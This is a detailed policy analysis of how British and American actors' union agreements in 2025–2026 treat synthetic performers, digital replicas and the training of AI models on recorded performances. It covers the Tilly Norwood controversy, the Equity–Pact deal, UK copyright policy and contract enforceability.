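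The condition about voices leaves a gap. SAG-AFTRA told members in *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica* (2024) that a character voiced by a live performer is not synthetic. A producer could therefore generate the face and body of a shop assistant, hire someone briefly to record the lines, and argue that the rule did not apply. The producer would pay the voice actor but hire no one for the on-screen work.

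### Tilly Norwood

Sailing was talking about Tilly Norwood, a character that the London production company Particle6 promotes as an "AI actress". Eline van der Velden, a Dutch former actor, founded Particle6. In autumn 2025 news spread that talent agencies were interested in signing the character, and actors including Emily Blunt and Whoopi Goldberg attacked the idea, The Laconia Daily Sun reported. According to *Tilly Norwood* (Watal, 2025), SAG-AFTRA objected that the character's makers had trained it on actors' performances without permission or payment.

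Van der Velden replied in a statement carried by Broadcast that the character was "a piece of art" and not a replacement for a human being. Particle6's *Tilly Norwood*, the character's website, later described it as an "awareness project" and called for rules on consent, likeness, credit and disclosure. Yet in July 2026 the company started developing *Misaligned*, a feature film with Tilly Norwood in the lead (Considine, 2026, *Particle6 announces feature starring AI character*). A leading role is normally an actor's job, so the film weakens the claim that the character replaces nobody. Van der Velden might answer that this part suits an AI character, since she said of the film that "art will be imitating life" (CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*).

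Briony Monroe, a Scottish actor, believes that she can see herself in Tilly Norwood. A colleague contacted her after noticing an image used to launch the character. In STV News' *'I believe my face was used to create an AI actress'*, Monroe said that one picture bore "a striking resemblance" to her. Particle6 called the likeness a coincidence. It said that it had developed the character from scratch without using Monroe's image, voice or personal data, and that it would never use a performer's likeness without consent and fair pay. Equity sought legal advice on Monroe's behalf.

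The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Monroe also said that the character's appearance changed in every clip and picture, which makes it less likely that the makers meant to copy her. There are so many actors that an invented face will probably resemble one of them. But only Particle6 knows what instructions and images it used, and Monroe has no easy way to check its denial.

Her complaint also exposes a weakness in the American definitions. A character that people recognise as a real performer is not synthetic. According to SAG-AFTRA's 2024 bulletin, it is a replica if someone created it to resemble that performer. A character that looks like a real actor by accident may be neither, and its producer could argue that no rule applied. The film contract's separate rule on instructions to AI systems would help little because it covers only a producer who enters both the performer's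 name and a facial feature. The American advertising contract that SAG-AFTRA (2025) summarised for members has a wider version of this rule, which applies to an identified performer's name, photograph, image or recording. The advertiser must get consent and pay at least the minimum session fee, the basic payment for a performer's work on a commercial.

Monroe's dispute is with a British company, so she has to rely on the UK laws that protect other actors poorly. Particle6 is in a stronger position. "Tilly Norwood" is a registered UK trade mark, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Tilly Norwood the AI actress spurring copyright wars*. The company also appears to claim ownership of the whole persona, but whether that claim would survive a challenge depends partly on what the makers used to create the character.

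### The test of "significant additional value"

Under the 2023 American contract, a producer who wanted a synthetic performer in a human role had to notify the union and bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any". The union could ask for money, but the producer did not have to justify using a synthetic performer. Some members thought this conceded too much. Justine Bateman, an actor and film-maker who had advised the union on AI during the talks, objected to the union accepting synthetic performers at all, according to Axios' *Actors get AI compensation in historic contract* (2023).

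In the contract that members ratified in June 2026, producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and agree that human performers will continue to work under the contract. They also say they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film.

A producer who wants to use a synthetic performer must first notify SAG-AFTRA and then bargain with it on a fixed schedule. If the producer breaks any of these commitments, the union can take the dispute to arbitration, a private hearing before someone whose decision binds both sides. The Association of Talent Agents' summary gives no deadlines, but the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expected the process to take roughly a month, including any arbitration, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*.

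"Do not intend" is weaker than "will not", because a producer could say that its intentions changed. The phrase still has some force, since the summary says the union can take violations of it to arbitration. The 2023 contract limited the remedy to damages, and the 2026 summary mentions no other remedy, so the union probably could not force a producer to remove the character from a finished film.

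Damages may exceed what a human would have earned in the role. This matters because a producer who ignored the rule and lost would otherwise pay only the wages it had tried to save. The summary gives no method for an arbitrator to calculate the larger sum.

For producers, the hardest part of the test is the comparison with a digital replica. The contract may count a replica as human performance for this purpose, so a producer has to show that the synthetic adds something a replica of a real performer could not. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that there is "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". The main difference is that a replica depicts a real person, who must consent and be paid. If the two are that similar in capability, few synthetics could pass on technical grounds.

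But the two sides did not agree on a definition of "significant additional value". It is unclear, for instance, whether saving money counts. "Value to the motion picture" most naturally means something that improves the film itself, but a producer could argue that money saved on a minor role pays for a better battle scene. The advertising contract avoids this argument by banning the use of synthetic performers "primarily or materially" to save money on hiring performers. Oddly, the film summary has no similar sentence.

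### The fee that the union did not get

People expected SAG-AFTRA to ask for a simpler measure, nicknamed the "Tilly tax". A producer who used a synthetic performer would have paid into a compensation fund what a union member would have earned for the role. This would have removed much of the financial reason for replacing actors. It would also have solved the problem of whom to pay, because the money would have gone to performers collectively.

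Two studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was a non-starter. The studios regarded synthetic performers as hypothetical and were reluctant to set contract terms for technology they had never used. Pact had objected to Equity's "future-facing" demands for much the same reason.

Advertisers had already accepted such a fee in 2025. An advertiser who adds a synthetic performer to a commercial with at least one human on camera must pay 1.5 session fees to the union's benefit funds, plus the contributions due on that sum and any applicable fees for showing the commercial. At the ordinary contribution rate of 23.5%, this comes to about 1.85 session fees before any fees for showing the commercial. A human at the minimum rate costs about 1.24 session fees for one session, so the synthetic performer can cost more. If no human appears on camera, the two sides must negotiate the amount. Advertising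 is a different business with different employers, but the clause shows that negotiators can set a price before synthetic performers are common.

The fee and the test discourage producers in different ways. A fee is predictable, and any producer willing to pay it can use as many synthetic performers as it likes. The test lets the union challenge the decision to use a synthetic performer, and the producer cannot know the cost of losing. Crabtree-Ireland argued that "uncertainty is itself a deterrent". RedShark News (2026) reported that union leaders expected the test to limit synthetic performers to a few unusual cases.

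Uncertainty could hurt the union too. If the first arbitrator takes a generous view of what adds value, other producers will use that decision in their own negotiations, and the contract runs until June 2030. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, was more hopeful because she thought bargaining over real projects would help the two sides write something more concrete next time. The test is promising, but there is no known decision applying it so far.

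### What the British deal says

Equity says the November 2026 deal includes safeguards that "prioritise human creativity in the industry". Fleming told Creamer that the deal ensured human performance was "valued and prioritised". Neither Equity nor Pact appears to have published the clause these phrases refer to.

The published phrases on synthetic performers read like a statement of principle that leaves every decision to the producer. They set no test and mention no notice period or penalty. A clause of this kind could instead ban synthetic performers unless they pass a test, or require the producer to tell Equity and discuss the plan. The same announcement was much more exact about self-tapes, for which casting directors must give 72 hours' notice and ask for no more than six pages.

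There are some reasons to think the full clause goes further. In June 2026 Equity was seeking the same AI provisions as SAG-AFTRA, according to The Canary, and the reported British terms on replicas borrow some American wording. But Fleming's list of what the American contract had established, quoted by Wiggin, included "a commitment to favour human performances" and not the test or the arbitration that support it. Equity was also asking its members to vote for the deal, so it had reason to mention a power to challenge synthetic performers if the deal included one.

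Equity probably won a statement of principle, perhaps with a promise to talk. Nothing public shows that British producers have a duty to choose a human performer.

The missing details matter more because the Equity–Pact agreement applies to actors through their individual contracts. When a producer fills a part with a synthetic performer, no actor has a contract for that part, so no actor can complain of a breach. Even a strongly worded preference for human performers would do little unless it gave Equity its own right to be told of the plan and to object.

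### A fox, a fall and a receptionist

The 2023 American contract acknowledged that producers customarily use digital technology to make non-human characters without hiring a performer, and it exempted those characters from the duty to notify and bargain. Jackson Lewis described the 2026 process as applying to human roles, so a talking fox in a family film, which would not pass for a human performer, is probably still exempt.

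The fox's voice is less straightforward. Film-makers have traditionally hired actors to voice animals, so SAG-AFTRA could argue that the exemption covers only the fox's appearance. The producer could answer that it covers the whole character. The British phrases might favour a human voice, because they concern human performance rather than human roles, but they don't indicate what would happen if the producer used software.

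A script might call for someone to fall from a burning tower when no stunt performer could do it safely. If the production has already hired an actor to play that character, the digital double will normally be a replica of the actor, and the replica rules apply. The question of using a synthetic performer arises only if nobody has been hired to play the character who falls.

The danger of the fall would not be enough to justify using a synthetic performer under the American test. Crabtree-Ireland said that the union would ask why the producer could not use a replica of one of its members. A replica of a stunt performer can fall from the tower just as safely, and the stunt performer gets paid. The producer would need another reason, such as a character who is supposed to be artificial. Under the British deal, a producer would reportedly need consent and have to pay to use a replica, but could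 perhaps avoid both by inventing a face. Unless the unpublished clause prevents this, the better protection for replicas gives the producer a small reason to use a synthetic performer instead.

The third role is a hotel receptionist with two lines, whom the producer wants to generate because it is cheaper. This is the clearest case for the American rule, because the role is human, an actor could easily play it, and a synthetic performer would add nothing that viewers would notice. To avoid hiring someone for a day, the producer would have to notify the union and spend perhaps a month on bargaining and arbitration, so most producers would hire the actor.

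The rule works less well if the producer says nothing. A synthetic receptionist should be hard to spot, since it meets the definition only if it passes for a human, and the union might not think one day's work worth an arbitration. A producer who wanted 40 such characters could also cover them all in a single negotiation, though the union would have more reason to fight. In Britain, if the deal contains only a principle, the producer could generate the receptionist without telling Equity, and the actors who depend on parts like this would never know the part had existed.

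### Freedom or limits

Synthetic performers appeal to producers mainly because they could save money. Particle6 claims that its AI methods can cut costs by 90%, but as Esquire Singapore's *What's All This Noise About AI Actress Tilly Norwood?* pointed out, the company does not specify how much of this comes from saving time and how much from avoiding salaries. Even a far smaller saving could decide whether a low-budget film gets made, and a film with three actors and two synthetic characters provides jobs that would not exist if it were never made. Producers can also fairly argue that artists have used computers to invent characters for decades, and that a union should not judge whether a character adds value to a story.

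The unions reply that a saving on wages comes directly from their members. Crabtree-Ireland acknowledged a real fear among actors that widespread use of the technology would greatly reduce work for those who are not stars. The small parts most easily replaced are often where actors start. An individual producer has no reason to consider that loss of work. Individual bargaining cannot correct it either, as it might when a star demands a high price for a replica, because the displaced actor takes no part in the negotiation.

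The comparison with a replica seems a reasonable compromise for productions that can afford it. It lets producers show almost anything the technology can make, as long as a real performer agrees and gets paid. It is harder to justify for a tiny production that could not otherwise be made, where a modest fee linked to the budget might work better.

Neither approach covers a producer who works outside the agreements. A company that makes a whole film with synthetic performers hires no actors, so it has little need for a contract with their union. Equity could influence such a film only through other things its makers need, including the recorded performances used to train AI models.

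## Training AI on recorded performances

A film-maker who uses a video model instead of hiring actors still depends on actors' work, because the model can only generate convincing people after learning from recordings of real ones. Equity wanted performers to have the right to give or refuse informed consent to this training. This was the union's main unresolved AI demand during the December 2025 ballot, but the deal Equity recommended eleven months later reportedly contains no explicit protection on training.

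### What a model takes from a performance

A California State Assembly committee describes training as exposing an AI system to data and letting it automatically explore the data's structure. The committee calls the resulting algorithm a "model".

To train a typical video generator, a developer first copies films onto its computers. Software cuts them into clips a few seconds long and writes a caption for each, such as "an old man reads a letter and starts to cry". A program then adds random noise to a clip, and the model uses the caption to help predict the clean version. The program measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, which may run into the billions, to make the next prediction more accurate. It repeats this for millions of clips. Eventually the model can produce a scene that nobody filmed, starting from pure noise and a caption.

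When a model is trained on an actor's scene as a grieving old man, the scene slightly influences how the model shows age and grief. The model doesn't normally keep a copy of the scene, although models sometimes reproduce material that appeared many times in their training data. The same footage could also improve software that tracks faces or removes safety wires from stunts, which few performers would mind. A clause requiring consent for all "training" would therefore cover much more than the creation of synthetic performers.

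A digital replica made from footage also comes from a trained model, but it must look like one particular actor to be useful. A general model learns from thousands of people, and the characters it generates may resemble none of them. Replica rules apply when a producer shows an identifiable performer, so they give an elderly actor no claim over an invented grandfather, even if the model learned to depict crying partly from his performance.

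He would also struggle to find out that a developer had used his work. Audiences can recognise an actor in a replica, but nobody can tell from an invented face which films the model was trained on. If a tester got the model to reproduce a recognisable shot, that would be strong evidence, though a failed attempt would prove very little.

His share of the result is just as hard to establish. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without his scenes and compare the two versions. This could cost as much as the original training, and with millions of other clips in the data, the versions would probably be indistinguishable. By that measure, his performance and nearly every other one were worth almost nothing, yet a model trained without any of them could not generate people at all. Adding up individual contributions measured this way therefore badly understates what performers contributed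 as a group. Because nobody can measure what each person added, any payment would have to follow an agreed rule, such as one based on screen time.

### The red line

The June 2025 open letter to Pact, which Televisual printed in full, called training "a red line in these negotiations". In December, The Canary's *Equity to ballot members over use of artificial intelligence in movies* (2025) reported Equity's argument that producers, content owners and third parties should not train AI on recorded performances or scans without informed consent, and that Pact had not given adequate assurances in the contract.

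Including third parties made this difficult. A producer can promise not to train a model on its films or license them to a developer, but it can't stop a stranger from copying them off a streaming service. It does have some control over its suppliers. The Producers Guild of America's *The Fine Print of AI Slideshow* (2025) advises American producers to ask whether an AI provider will train on their data, and to avoid tools with vague policies on training. Without that check, an editor who uploads unreleased scenes to an online tool could accidentally give them to a developer. Equity could reasonably have asked for a duty to check suppliers' terms.

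Pact thought the future was too uncertain to agree to such terms. But if, as it said, none of its members were using performers' data to create new content, a promise to ask first would have changed little for them in 2025. Producers may have wanted to keep that option open or feared that a broad clause would cover ordinary editing software, but their public statements don't make clear which.

Pact took a firmer view of consent when the rights belonged to its own members. In February 2025 it joined the BBC, ITV, Sky and several large production companies in campaigning against the automatic inclusion of British creative works in generative models (Pact, *UK TV, film and audio companies call on Government*, 2025). Producers wanted technology companies to respect their rights over films, much as performers wanted producers to respect theirs over performances. The two cases differ because producers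 usually own the copyright and carry the financial risk, while performers sign over most of their rights for a fee. Still, Pact can't easily argue that seeking permission is unworkable in principle when it expects AI developers to do so.

Equity told members in November 2026 that the offer had no explicit protections against using performances for training, according to EconoTimes's summary of a Guardian report. The offer may still protect performers indirectly. The reported rule that only people with a legitimate business need may open a replica file should prevent a supplier from training its own product on that file. But a producer might argue that training an in-house model is a business need, and the rule does not cover ordinary footage, which makes up nearly all of a film.

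Neither side appears to have explained publicly why the demand failed. Equity may have decided that better pay and replica terms were worth more to members than holding out, which would be defensible after more than two years of talks. The outcome is still a retreat from Equity's 2025 red line. Fleming's claim, reported by Creamer, that the deal has the best AI provisions in the business also needs qualifying, because some American performers already have a contractual right to refuse training.

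### Who can license a film

Equity raised the issue of licensing well before the ballot, in a February 2025 letter to the BBC, Disney, ITV, Pact, the audiobook company Audible and the video games trade body UKIE. In the letter, it claimed that content owners were "capitalising" on AI companies' demand for material by selling them licences, according to a Deadline report reposted as mediaboyukblog's *UK Actors Union Threatens Court Action To BBC, ITV, Disney & Pact* (2025). Equity said such deals had to respect performers' property rights and data protection law, and threatened to go to court if they did not.

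The obvious seller of a licence to train AI on a film is the owner of its copyright, usually the producer or a studio or broadcaster that has bought it. The seller also needs the performers' rights in the recording, and Pact and Equity can each find support in the 2021 cinema agreement for their position on those rights.

A producer would justify training AI on a film by citing the actor's transfer of rights and consent to the "fullest use" of the work, since copying the film onto a developer's computers is arguably one more use. An actor would point to the rule that normally limits a recording to the film named in the contract. The producer could answer that the rule is meant to stop producers from putting the footage into another film, and that a model trained on the footage doesn't show it to anyone.

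The producer seems to have the stronger argument on who owns the rights, because the transfer is so broad, but the actor seems to have the stronger one on whether the producer has kept its promise about how it will use the recording. An actor who won on that point would probably have a claim against the producer for breach of contract, but that claim probably could not force the developer to withdraw the model. No British court appears to have ruled on this.

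The agreement may at least entitle some actors to money, because it grants a 3% royalty on ways of exploiting a recording that were unknown in 2021. Image generators trained on captioned pictures already existed when the agreement took effect that April, so a producer could argue that AI training was a known use. Performers could reply that nobody was then selling feature films for AI training. Even if the performers won, the sums might be small. If a studio licensed 500 films for £5 million, each film would earn £10,000 and its whole cast would share £300.

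Most films in a studio's catalogue are older than the 2021 agreement, and their actors signed different contracts. Equity's letter asked for consent, transparency and payment for "historical, current and future use". A clause in the new Pact deal could have covered future films, but it would probably not have changed contracts that actors signed decades ago.

Data protection law could matter more for older work, since actors who sign over their performers' rights keep their rights over their personal data. They may be able to object if a company sends recognisable footage of them to an AI developer.

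*Protected Works* (2024), a letter from the Creators' Rights Alliance to company chief executives, stated on behalf of more than 500,000 creators that they did not authorise AI training on their works without a licence, and expressly included performers' rights. Such a notice can help people who still own those rights, but it cannot take back rights that an actor has already transferred to a producer.

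The distinction could also affect public policy. Deadline reported that the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan proposed a training dataset of "copyright-cleared" British media. A broadcaster might be able to clear the copyright in its archive without asking any actors, so Equity has reason to watch how the government defines "copyright-cleared".

### UK policy after the opt-out plan

Under UK law, anyone who copies copyrighted films in Britain to train a commercial model generally needs permission. An exception for computer analysis of texts and data covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a much wider exception that would let developers train on published works unless the owners opted out.

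The minister Chris Bryant told MPs that the plan would give developers better access to content while letting rights holders control its use. Booth's *Creatives reject plan to ease copyright law for training AI systems* reported that a coalition of creative organisations rejected the plan the next day and asked the government to enforce existing law. Equity called the plan "legalising theft". BECS's *The Government published its long awaited report on copyright and AI yesterday* said that opting out would be unworkable. The right to opt out would also usually have belonged to the producer rather than the actor, so a studio could have declined to opt out and sold a film to a developer even if an actor in it objected to training.

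In March 2026 a House of Lords committee urged ministers to rule out any new exception of this kind, as Australia had done, and to make developers reveal which works they had used, according to Lovelace in *Charting Gen AI*. The government only partly followed this advice, saying in its statement of 18 March on the UK Parliament website that it "no longer has a preferred option" and that finding a solution would take time. Equity welcomed a "marked change of approach", Jarvis (2026) reports in *Equity welcomes government’s shift in AI copyright policy*.

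The existing rules therefore remain in force, but ministers have not promised to keep them. They do not appear to have proposed a replacement plan by early December 2026.

UK copyright covers only copying that takes place in the UK, and a developer can train a model elsewhere. In 2025 the picture agency Getty Images dropped the central part of its case against the AI company Stability AI because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. The High Court then held that a model that stores no copies of its training images is not itself an infringing copy. A higher court could decide differently, but the case shows why performers could not rely on copyright alone, even after the government dropped its plan.

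### What American unions obtained

Actors in the United States wanted a ban on AI training in 2023. In SAG-AFTRA's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI*, members asked why the union had not won one in that year's film contract. SAG-AFTRA answered that the experts it consulted disagreed about the best approach to AI. It also thought that a general ban on AI could backfire, because the union could not control companies it did not bargain with. Equity faces the same limit. If British producers refused to license their films, a developer could still buy foreign ones or copy films without permission.

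The 2023 contract for Hollywood's writers did not regulate AI training but reserved their right to argue that such training was unlawful or broke the agreement, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Under a rule the writers won three years later, a company must tell the Writers Guild in writing when it licenses scripts to a third party to train a commercial AI system open to the public, and the guild can then discuss the arrangement and any payment, according to Jackson Lewis. The directors' 2026 contract also has transparency rules on such licences.

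Notice would have been a realistic compromise for Equity, since it does not require predicting how the technology will develop and places no burden on producers who license nothing. It is a modest right, though, because the writers cannot veto a licence and the duty as described does not cover a studio that trains a private model on its own scripts.

The terms screen actors obtained in 2026 are less certain. AI CERTs, which sells AI certification courses, reported that studios must notify SAG-AFTRA in writing before training public models on performances. Jackson Lewis, a better source on employment contracts, attributed that kind of rule to the writers' contract and said the actors' terms mainly cover replicas and synthetic performers. AI CERTs may have confused the two contracts, or Jackson Lewis may have omitted a clause from its short summary.

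American performers have made the most progress on this issue in advertising. The commercials contract negotiated in 2025 bars advertisers from using performers' data to train AI without their consent, according to a SAG-AFTRA announcement. SAG-AFTRA's *Board Approves Commercials Contracts* (2025) called these the union's first restrictions on training generative models with performers' work. Employers had therefore accepted a consent rule before Pact told Equity that the union's demands went beyond established safeguards. But Pact could fairly say that advertisers have less to lose, because an old commercial is rarely worth as much as an old film.

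American performers had a consent rule for AI training in advertising but, at most, a notice rule in film, so Equity's promise to accept "no less than the global industry standard" meant little on training.

### Asking companies for their data

Equity's other approach, helping members ask companies for copies of their personal data, did not depend on Pact. Under UK law a company normally has a month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex. In November 2025 Fleming said the campaign had made companies willing to discuss payment.

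That is plausible because the requests are easy to send and can be hard to answer. An AI developer may have millions of video clips that are not labelled with names. To find one actor, it might have to search them all with face recognition, which raises its own privacy problems. The developer could reply that it cannot identify the actor in its data, but if hundreds of performers asked, its lawyers might find it easier to talk to the performers' union.

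Little public evidence is available to test Fleming's claim. Neither Equity nor any company appears to have published how many requests members sent, how many received a useful answer or whether anyone was paid. Some companies were also talking to Equity for other reasons. In its February 2025 letter, the union mentioned "productive conversations" with businesses that hired its members specifically to make training material. Those businesses needed performers' cooperation anyway, and they show that some developers will pay for recordings made with consent.

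Recent legal developments in Europe could help both performers and AI companies. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) reported that the EU's data protection board published draft guidelines in July confirming that the EU's GDPR applies when developers collect personal data from the internet for training. But according to Jenner & Block's *When Can We Refuse to Reply to a Data Subject Access Request?*, a judgment under the GDPR found that even a person's first request for their data can be abusive if its real purpose is to prepare a compensation claim. British courts don't have to follow new EU decisions, but companies could cite this one against a campaign that its leader has linked to payment. Performers who sincerely wanted to know what a developer held, as most presumably did, would have a good answer.

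### Consent, collective payment or free use

Performers have a strong case for individual consent to AI training on their scans. A scan is intimate, the producer already needs the actor's cooperation to make it, and the actor may be helping to build a competitor. Olivia Williams told The Guardian that a production should use such footage only for the scene in question and then delete it "on all formats", which would prevent its use in later training.

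Consent protects actors much less when a developer wants ordinary film footage. The developer can replace an actor who refuses with another who agrees, and the resulting model will be about as good. The actor who refused then faces the same competition from the model but receives no money. Consent is also hard to organise for old films, because a large cast may include people who have died or cannot be traced. For new films, a producer could make permission a condition of the job.

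Collective licensing avoids some of these difficulties. A union or a collecting society such as BECS would negotiate one price for a large body of work and divide the money by an agreed rule. Nobody would have to calculate the value of a single performance, and developers would find it harder to do without thousands of actors than to ignore one. The main objection is that performers who think the technology will destroy their profession would refuse to license their work at any price. A collective licence could include their work anyway and pay them a small sum for it.

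The objection is weaker if individuals can withdraw their work, though a licence would be worth less to developers if many stars did so. The form of payment also matters. A publishing executive told Digiday that a company selling its content to an AI business should assume the upfront payment will be the last. Publishers therefore preferred deals that combined a flat fee with payments linked to use. Performers already receive secondary payments when a film continues to earn money, so they would have good reason to ask for the same kind of deal.

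The scale at which a model can work seems enough to justify paying the performers it learned from, even if it learns no more from any one of them than a student would. An actor who has studied a thousand films can still do only one job at a time, while a model can supply performances to every producer at once, including any who would otherwise have hired those performers. Supporters of free use can argue that actors have always learned by watching one another, and that nobody owns a way of showing grief. Licences would also favour the largest AI companies, which can afford them, and might push smaller developers to countries with looser rules.

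The most workable combination seems to be individual consent for scans and collective licensing for finished films, with a right to withdraw. Both depend on performers finding out what developers have used. Pact's members could reveal which films they license, but only a law like the one the Lords committee proposed could make developers disclose films they had copied without asking.

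## The November 2026 deal, the members' vote and enforcement

Equity accepted the lack of a training clause as part of a wider deal on pay, repeat fees and working conditions. Members could only approve or reject the whole package.

### From the January offer to the November deal

After Pact's January offer, Fleming said the coming weeks would be "instrumental" in securing AI protections, BroadwayWorld reported. The talks went on for another ten months, and neither side said much about them in public.

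In June, after the American vote, Fleming set the new SAG-AFTRA terms as Equity's minimum on AI. He also argued that if producers found American standards on AI acceptable, they should match American royalties wherever the British agreements had nothing as good. The Canary quoted this demand in full.

This gave Pact a reason to hesitate, because accepting the American contract as a benchmark for AI would have made it harder to reject the same contract as a benchmark for royalties, which could cost producers far more. That may help explain why the "closing weeks" Fleming hoped for in June lasted until November, but neither side has confirmed it.

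By November 2026 Pact had agreed to some of the AI protections Equity wanted. Equity recommended those terms to its members instead of holding the statutory ballot it had threatened.

The Pact deal would be the first with AI protections for performers to reach most of the UK film and television industry. Equity described the result as the first collective AI protections for performers in UK film and television, according to C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers* (2026), but its agreement for S4C programmes already had AI terms in June.

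### Pay and working conditions

Minimum fees would rise most for the most expensive films. For films with budgets above £50 million, they would go up by 24.1% over three years, including 17% in the first year, EconoTimes reported. The rise would be 13.5% for films with budgets between £30 million and £50 million, and 9% for television.

A £100 minimum fee for an actor in one of the biggest films would rise to £117 in the first year and £124.10 by the third, an increase of about 3% a year after the first. SAG-AFTRA's minimums also rise by 3% each July from 2026 to 2029, according to the Association of Talent Agents, so British fees would grow at about the same rate as American ones after the first year. The 13.5% rise for the next band of films would fit a rise of 7% followed by two of 3%, though EconoTimes gave no yearly figures for it.

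Part of the 17% probably makes up for pay having fallen behind inflation. The 2021 film agreement provided for rises of 2% a year, and UK inflation passed 11% in late 2022. The 9% for television is slightly less than 3% a year, so if prices rose by 3% a year, a television actor on the minimum would be no better off.

Few independent British films cost close to £30 million, so the biggest increases would mostly benefit performers on American-funded productions. Neither EconoTimes nor Creamer gave a percentage for cheaper films, though Fleming told Creamer that Equity had worked with lower-budget producers on "increases and improvements". All these figures are minimums, so they matter most to performers who lack the bargaining power to negotiate more.

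The agreement would cover 10 years of television use instead of 15, which Equity said would bring secondary payments sooner. If the period for a series began in 2028, those payments could start in 2038 instead of 2043. The change would bring no extra money to the cast of a programme that nobody wants to show after ten years, but it is a step towards Equity's 2024 proposal to base these fees on how long a production stays available. Neither account says whether Equity also obtained the American royalties Fleming had asked for in June.

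The new rules on self-tapes set a notice period and a page limit, and would also stop casting directors from requiring actors to find someone to read the other parts. Producers would have to provide adequate hair and make-up for artists of all ethnicities and commit to casting disabled artists in disabled roles. The deal also includes principles on bullying and harassment, with training and reporting on sexual harassment. Members had reason to want these, since a 2026 Equity survey found low confidence in employers' efforts to tackle the problem. Creamer's report also lists an environmental rider.

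Neither Creamer nor EconoTimes mentions any new limit on special stipulations, the individual clauses that replace standard terms, although Equity had asked for one in 2024. How well the AI terms protect performers could depend on those clauses.

### The vote and its result

Nearly 8,000 members had until noon on 30 November to vote. Fleming said it was the first time that all featured artists (performers with individual roles, as opposed to extras) and stunt performers had voted on new terms.

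Neither Equity nor Pact appears to have announced the result or turnout by the first week of December 2026. The first reports of the deal do not mention an organised campaign against it, but they appeared on the second day of voting, and opposition may have formed later.

Equity's other recent votes suggest members probably accepted the deal. Its West End members approved a three-year agreement by 98% on a turnout of 75%, according to the Society of London Theatre's *Equity members ratify new three-year West End Agreement*. The West End agreement raised minimum rates by at least 13.5%. The S4C agreement, which raised minimum fees by 7.5%, passed unanimously, Morning Star reported.

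Neither of those votes followed a public campaign for a term that the union then failed to get. The most likely opponents of the Pact deal were the 1,472 people who signed the June 2025 open letter calling AI training a red line. If all of them were eligible and voted no, and turnout matched the 75% in the December ballot, they would have made up about a quarter of the vote, so opponents would have needed to persuade many more members.

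Members could vote yes without liking the AI terms. A stunt performer, for example, might have voted for the 17% but thought the replica rules too weak. The December ballot covered only AI, so the two results will not be directly comparable. The union's own procedures governed the vote, and the 50% turnout rule for statutory ballots did not apply.

If members accepted the deal, it will run from January 2027 to 31 December 2029. SAG-AFTRA's contract expires six months later, so Equity may have to negotiate its next AI terms before it knows what American performers will get, whereas in 2026 it could point to terms the studios had just signed with SAG-AFTRA. If members rejected the deal, the existing agreements will stay in force without AI terms, and Equity will have to reopen the talks or organise a statutory ballot.

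### Producers and performers covered by the deal

Pact represents most UK film and television production companies, The Canary reported. The terms reach an actor through the actor's own contract, so even a company outside Pact promises to follow the agreement if it hires someone on the agreement's standard form. A company makes no such promise if it writes its own contract without referring to the agreement.

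The new terms should also apply to American streamers that base their British contracts on the Pact agreements, though when and how may depend on the wording of each company's contract.

The deal doesn't cover commercials, video games or the programmes that the BBC and ITV make in-house, for which they have their own agreements with Equity. S4C's independent producers have the Welsh agreement until the end of 2027. An actor who worked on a Pact thriller, a Welsh drama and a game in 2027 could have different rights over a replica on each.

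Performers who do not belong to Equity get the same terms as members if they sign the standard form, but they had no vote on those terms. Based on Fleming's estimate of union membership, as many as one in four artists could be in this position.

Background artists, or extras, are in a weaker position. In 2024 Equity also wanted AI protections for them, according to Entertainment Partners. But Creamer describes the November deal as covering featured artists and stunts, and extras on Pact productions have a separate agreement. Neither Equity nor Pact appears to have said whether that agreement will get AI terms. Without them, a producer might need an actor's permission for every new project, while an extra in the same scene might have signed away any later use on the day of filming.

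The new replica terms may not cover contracts signed before January 2027. Film performers authorise Equity to negotiate changes for them, so Equity and Pact could in principle have applied the terms to existing contracts, but neither has said that they did. New terms more often apply only to people hired after the starting date. An actor who signed in November 2026 for a film shooting in March would therefore be wise to ask for the new terms in writing.

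Old scans would probably stay under the permission the actor gave at the time. A producer with blanket consent from 2024 could argue that it may still use the scan in 2028. The actor would have the best chance of changing that if the same producer wanted to hire them again, because their agent could ask for limits on the old scan as a condition of the new job.

### Whether an individual contract can weaken the terms

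A producer can still use a special stipulation to ask an actor for blanket consent, unless the new replica terms are among the few clauses that such a stipulation cannot change. An actor who signs will have little ground for complaint later, because the consent will be part of the contract.

There is a reasonable case for allowing some changes. A star may want to license a replica for five sequels at once in return for a very large fee, and should not need the union's approval to do so. But the same freedom is dangerous for an actor with two lines, who is likely to be offered a similar clause without the large fee.

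Equity and Pact could separate these cases by pay, for instance by allowing only performers who earn at least ten times the minimum to waive project-specific consent. Stars could then still negotiate, but a producer could not remove the rule for an actor with two lines. A complete ban on changes would be simpler to enforce but would stop some deals that both sides wanted.

### How far the agreement is enforceable

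Creamer reported that the deal puts many terms into "an enforceable agreement" for the first time, but it is probably not enforceable between Equity and Pact in the strict legal sense. Section 179 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 conclusively presumes that a union and employers did not intend their collective agreement to be a legally binding contract, unless the agreement is in writing and states that they did.

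British collective agreements rarely include such a statement, and neither side has said that this one does. Without it, neither Equity nor Pact could sue the other for breaking a promise in the agreement, so the rule gives the union some protection too.

In the United States, by contrast, collective agreements are legally binding, and SAG-AFTRA can take a studio to arbitration in its own name. An American clause could therefore lose some of its force in the British agreement even if the drafters copied it word for word.

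Courts enforce an actor's own contract like any other contract. When an actor signs a form that incorporates the collective agreement, the producer promises that actor the minimum fee and, under the new deal, the right to refuse a further use of a replica. "Enforceable" is accurate for terms like these. It should also be accurate for the duty to provide suitable hair and make-up, since that duty concerns how the producer treats an individual it has hired.

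However, courts do not treat every clause of a collective agreement as a promise to each worker. In *Malone v British Airways* (2010), cabin crew tried to enforce minimum crew numbers that their union had agreed with the airline. The Court of Appeal held that individuals could not do so, partly because a few objectors could then have stopped flights. A general commitment to value human performance is more like a crew-numbers clause than a clause setting a fee, so an actor who sued over it would probably lose, even with a contract on the same production.

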